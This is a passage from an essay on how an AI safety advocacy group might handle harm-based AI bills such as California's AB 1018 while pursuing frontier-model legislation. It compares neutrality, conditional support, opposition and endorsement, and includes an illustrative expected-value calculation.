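Ball would object that staying quiet harms people. He writes in Hyperdimensional that Western policymakers are "sleepwalking" into a system of forms and assessments, and will continue unless people push back together. If the people who best understand AI stay quiet, legislators may never hear that a bill's definition covers half the software in an office. This objection is serious when nobody else is speaking, but the legislature had already heard this complaint about AB 1018, which had more than 80 registered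 opponents. A safety group's opposition would have added little. The case for staying neutral is weaker in a small state with a short session and few lobbyists, where the same letter could be the only informed criticism the committee receives.

A neutral group should have a two-line statement ready for anyone who asks, because opponents can otherwise describe its silence as support. Neutrality is failing if reporters or legislators keep assigning the group to one side, or if the group gives a vague answer when an ally's director asks for a straight one. The group should reconsider its position whenever an amendment brings frontier models into the bill.

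### Asking for changes

Anthropic's response to SB 1047 is an example of a position between support and opposition, although it concerned a frontier bill. In July 2024 the company wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if amended. Ball, a speaker on the Lawfare podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), called "support if amended" California's polite way of saying oppose, but he thought the letter was a turning point.

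He recalled the letter complaining that the whistleblower section was so broad it would have covered janitors and cafeteria workers, and that a company could have faced heavy liability for a small procedural violation even if its model had harmed nobody. The final amendments required developers to publish their safety plans, and courts would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care largely by comparing its plan with those of its peers. Anthropic then came out in support, according to Astral Codex Ten.

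A safety group shouldn't expect the same success with a discrimination bill. Anthropic was one of the few companies that SB 1047 would have regulated, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor on the podcast, worried that legislators deferred too much to such companies. A nonprofit that will never have to comply with a hiring law has less leverage. It has the most leverage over clauses in its own field, such as AB 1018's audit rules.

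"Oppose unless amended" is stronger, and it suits a bill with one or two serious faults that a drafter could fix quickly. Suppose a bill's definition of a developer would make a university lab liable for discrimination whenever someone else used its free model to screen tenants. The group can oppose the bill until the sponsor exempts labs that don't sell the model for that purpose. Once the sponsor adds the exemption, the group has to withdraw its opposition, even if it has since found other faults. If it keeps adding demands, the next sponsor won't bother to negotiate. The position has also failed if newspapers drop the words "unless amended" and the group can't get a correction, or if the sponsor says the bill won't be amended further.

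Private comments are the easiest way to seek a change, because a sponsor can accept a better definition without appearing to give in. Ball complained on the podcast that SB 1047's backers were unwilling to change its core provisions until the end, so an early private conversation is more useful than a late public letter. But private comments tend to leak. If the group tells the sponsor that the bill is a disaster and tells the labour federation that it has no view, it should expect each to learn what it told the other.

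### A rule adopted in advance

A safety group can also publish a policy of taking positions only on frontier provisions. If a broad AI bill included an audit rule for frontier developers, the group would comment on that rule and leave the rest of the bill to others. This has advantages over deciding bill by bill. A union is unlikely to feel snubbed by a group that also took no position on the last ten employment bills, and a sceptical legislator can check the record to see whether the group limits its requests.

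Such a rule could leave the group silent when a terrible bill is about to pass. The group can deal with this by writing down a few exceptions. A bill that would obstruct safety testing or preempt frontier laws should count as a frontier matter whatever its title. The group has to keep the exceptions few, because the rule would mean nothing if it commented on every second harm-based bill. The rule could also look like an excuse, especially if the group adopts it in the week an ally asks for help, so the group can publish it between legislative sessions.

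The rule suits an organisation whose donors, staff and expertise all concern frontier models. It wouldn't suit Encode, which also works on present harms.

### Opposing the bill

Ball makes the most developed case for opposition. He thinks rules on uses can stop people from trying a useful technology. On the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, he gives the example of a California order that asks companies bidding for government work to list all the relevant ways they use generative AI. He compares this to asking a bidder to list every way it uses computers. A firm that can't answer might do the whole job on paper. If a harm-based bill has this effect across the economy and does little to reduce catastrophic risk, safety advocates who believe in the benefits of AI have good reason to say so.

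Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor on the podcast, disputed the general claim. He thinks regulating AI by use is the only realistic future. In his own profession, for example, a lawyer who uses AI to write a brief must still check that the cases it cites are real, and regulators could work out suitable duties for dentists or builders in the same way. Ball replied that he objects to new rules written on the assumption that every industry needs them. He would start with existing law and change it only where experience had shown a gap, as with malicious deepfakes. Their views are closer than they sound, because on either one a group should ask which of the bill's duties existing law doesn't already impose, and oppose only what goes further without good reason.

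Sceptics of regulation may not reward a safety group for opposing a burdensome bill, though the tactical argument for opposing it assumes they will. While New York's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature in 2025, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) complained about writers who accept the need for targeted rules on catastrophic risk but then oppose the actual bills. It named Frazier, who had criticised the RAISE Act, and Ball, for his commentaries on SB 1047. Frazier had said in 2024 that he found a patchwork of state laws unhelpful and wanted Congress to act, so a safety group couldn't have won his support for a state frontier law by testifying against a different state law.

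Ball is a better prospect, since he came to accept SB 53. But he and the Reason Foundation praised what was in the bill. They can't have been rewarding opposition to the big California discrimination bills, because none of the groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk had registered any. If sceptics will support a narrow frontier bill anyway, opposing somebody else's broad bill may win little extra support.

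Some opponents don't want to be won over. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht explains why David Sacks, the White House adviser, attacked safety advocates but not people who worry about jobs or mental health. Powerful Republicans share those worries, so attacking people who hold them would start a fight inside the party. Safety advocates were a more convenient target because they were outside the party, and denouncing a discrimination bill wouldn't bring them inside it.

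The case for opposing a harm-based bill is stronger when a particular legislator with a vote on the group's frontier bill has said that the group's stance on the harm-based bill matters. It is also stronger when respected civil-liberties groups already oppose the bill, as two did with AB 2930. Before opposing, the group should consult the sponsor of its frontier bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Lawfare that people are worried about algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs as well as catastrophe, and he voted for AB 1018 in committee. A group that supported SB 53 and opposed AB 1018 would have been opposing a bill its own sponsor voted for. Opposition is failing if business lobbyists quote the group's letter against the harm-based bill and then testify against the frontier bill.

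### What a group may honestly say

A stance on a harm-based bill can be wrong to take even if it helps the frontier bill. A group that endorses a bill is telling legislators that it thinks they should pass it. If the group thinks the bill would do more harm than good, the endorsement is false, even if an ally gives something valuable in return.

A group's members and the voters who read its scorecard haven't agreed to discount its endorsements, even if everyone in the state capital knows that organisations trade them, much as legislators trade votes. Safety advocates also depend unusually heavily on trust, because they ask legislators to believe technical claims about dangerous models that few legislators can check. A legislator who has caught them praising a bill they privately think is bad has reason to doubt those claims too.

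Leicht makes a related point about AI policy groups that adopted conservative language after Trump's re-election. Political staff noticed the motive, he argues, and began to see groups that had once seemed like neutral experts as ordinary political operators. Some of these groups did agree with Republicans but had pretended to favour the Democrats under Biden, so their sincere statements also looked insincere. Leicht argues from political experience rather than data, and he was writing about party allegiance, but the same mechanism would apply to a safety group that praises labour's bill in California and condemns a near-identical one in Texas.

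A group can honestly endorse an omnibus bill even if it dislikes some provisions, as long as it thinks the whole bill is worth passing, and it can say which parts it would have left out. This is close to Mowshowitz's position. Opposition should be honest too, so a group that thinks a discrimination bill is mildly useful shouldn't try to impress sceptics by testifying that it is dangerous.

Silence about a bad bill is usually acceptable. Legislatures consider over a thousand AI bills a year, and nobody assumes that a small nonprofit approves of every bill it doesn't mention. Silence becomes misleading if the group claims to review every important AI bill and leaves out one that would embarrass an ally. The group also has a stronger duty to speak when it knows something that others don't. If its researchers realise that a reporting clause would discourage developers from testing their models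 for dangerous abilities, the committee considering the bill may not hear this from anyone else.

Leicht's proposal for several organisations raises a similar problem. Two groups that share a donor can honestly take different positions if they disagree. But if the donor assigns one to endorse a bill and the other to oppose it so that each can collect favours, the groups are misleading legislators about their views.

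### A worked example

Once a group has ruled out the positions it can't honestly take, it can compare the rest. Start with the choice between opposition and neutrality, and consider only the frontier bill. The group needs four estimates:

- *q* is the chance that sceptics notice the opposition and give the group credit for it.
- *g* is how much the frontier bill's chance of passing rises if they do.
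- *r* is the chance that allies withdraw from the frontier bill.
- *l* is how much the bill's chance falls if they do.

Opposition is better for the frontier bill if the average gain from sceptics (*q* × *g*) is greater than the average loss from allies (*r* × *l*).

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that sceptics give credit, which would raise the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. The average gain is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that allies leave, which would lower the bill's chance by 8 points. The average loss is 4 points. A bill with a 40% chance under neutrality would have a 37.5% chance under opposition, so the group should stay neutral. If the allies' departure would lower the chance by only 2 points, the average loss falls to 1 point, and opposition is better by half a point.

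The same calculation applies to endorsement, except that the gain now comes from allies and the loss from sceptics. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an ally returns the favour, which would gain 5 points, and a 30% chance that sceptics punish the endorsement, which would lose 4. The expected gain is 1 point and the expected loss is 1.2, so neutrality is slightly better. If the ally firmly promises to lobby for the frontier bill, and the chance that it helps rises to 60%, the expected gain becomes 3 points and endorsement is better.

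| Choice compared with neutrality | Average gain | Average loss | Better for the frontier bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose; allies' departure costs 8 points | 1.5 | 4.0 | Neutrality |
| Oppose; allies' departure costs 2 points | 1.5 | 1.0 | Opposition |
| Endorse; ally makes no promise | 1.0 | 1.2 | Neutrality, barely |
| Endorse; ally promises to lobby | 3.0 | 1.2 | Endorsement |

Nobody can estimate these chances to the nearest percentage point, so it is more useful to find the probability at which the best choice changes. In the first row, opposing the bill is the better choice only if the chance that allies leave is below about 19% (1.5 divided by 8). Estimates of 40% and 60% therefore lead to the same choice, and the group only has to judge whether the chance is below about one-fifth. A private call to the allies' legislative directors may settle that.

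The formula assumes that the gain and the loss add up, which can fail in a close vote. Suppose a frontier bill needs 21 votes and already has them. Opposing the harm-based bill has a 30% chance of bringing in two sceptics and a 50% chance of driving away a union that controls three votes. If the union leaves, the frontier bill fails even if the sceptics come, so opposition turns a certain win into an even chance. Now suppose the frontier bill has only 20 votes and no other way to gain one. It fails if the group stays neutral. If the group opposes the harm-based bill, the frontier bill passes only if the sceptics come and the union stays, which has a 15% chance if the two events are independent. The group should therefore avoid the risk when it already has the votes, but may reasonably take it when it would otherwise be certain to lose.

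So far the example has ignored the harm-based bill's own effects on people. To include them, suppose the frontier law is worth 100 units, so that each percentage point of its chance of passing is worth 1 unit. In the first row of the table, opposition then reduces the frontier bill's expected value by a net 2.5 units. Suppose also that the group thinks the harm-based bill would do 50 units of harm, and that its opposition would cut that bill's chance of passing by 6 points. That prevents 3 units of harm on average, which makes opposition better than neutrality by half a unit. But 6 points is a lot of influence for one small organisation. If its opposition cuts the chance by only 1 point, it prevents half a unit of harm on average, and neutrality is still better by 2 units.

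The harm-based bill's merits can also be a reason not to oppose it. In the second row, opposition helps the frontier bill by half a unit. If the group thinks the harm-based bill would do 20 units of good, and opposing it would lower its chance of passing by 4 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.8 units, which is more than the gain. A safety group that cares about fair hiring should count that benefit even if fair hiring is another organisation's mission.

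A calculation for one session also leaves out effects on later sessions. Allies who leave in 2027 may still be absent in 2029, and a reputation for fairness among sceptics may last as long. A group that expects to return with a stronger frontier bill should count these effects, which will often be larger than any in the table.

### Announcing the decision

The group should tell its allies its position before anyone else. A union's legislative director who learns about the group's letter from a chamber of commerce lobbyist will suspect the group of working with the chamber. A phone call a few days before the letter goes out gives her time to object, correct a misreading of the bill, or warn her board. The group should then call the author of the harm-based bill and the sponsor of its own frontier bill, so that neither first learns of its position at a hearing.

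The letter should name the clause and explain what is wrong with it. A complaint that "this bill will destroy innovation" gives the bill's author nothing to fix. A more useful letter might read: "Section 4 requires a yearly impact assessment from any employer that ranks applicants with software. We ask the committee to exempt employers with fewer than 50 staff, whatever product they use. We support the notice and appeal requirements in sections 5 and 6." This wording shows allies that the group still wants applicants to know about the software, and sceptics that it has thought about small firms.

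Proposing a substitute also shows that the group isn't merely trying to stop the bill. A group that objects to impact assessments might propose that the software company test the product once and give every customer the results, so that each employer doesn't have to repeat the work. If the group has no substitute, it should say whether it would prefer existing law to the bill, because the committee will have to choose between them.

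The group should send its own letter rather than sign the chamber's joint one, which may contain claims about the bill that the group doesn't believe. Its letter should leave out guesses about motives. Ball's phrase "unholy alliance" suited a newsletter, but a safety group may need to talk to members of that alliance later. The letter should also state what would change the group's position. The advertisements Leicht describes would have shown a legislator that the group behind them was angry, but not what she could offer to win its support.
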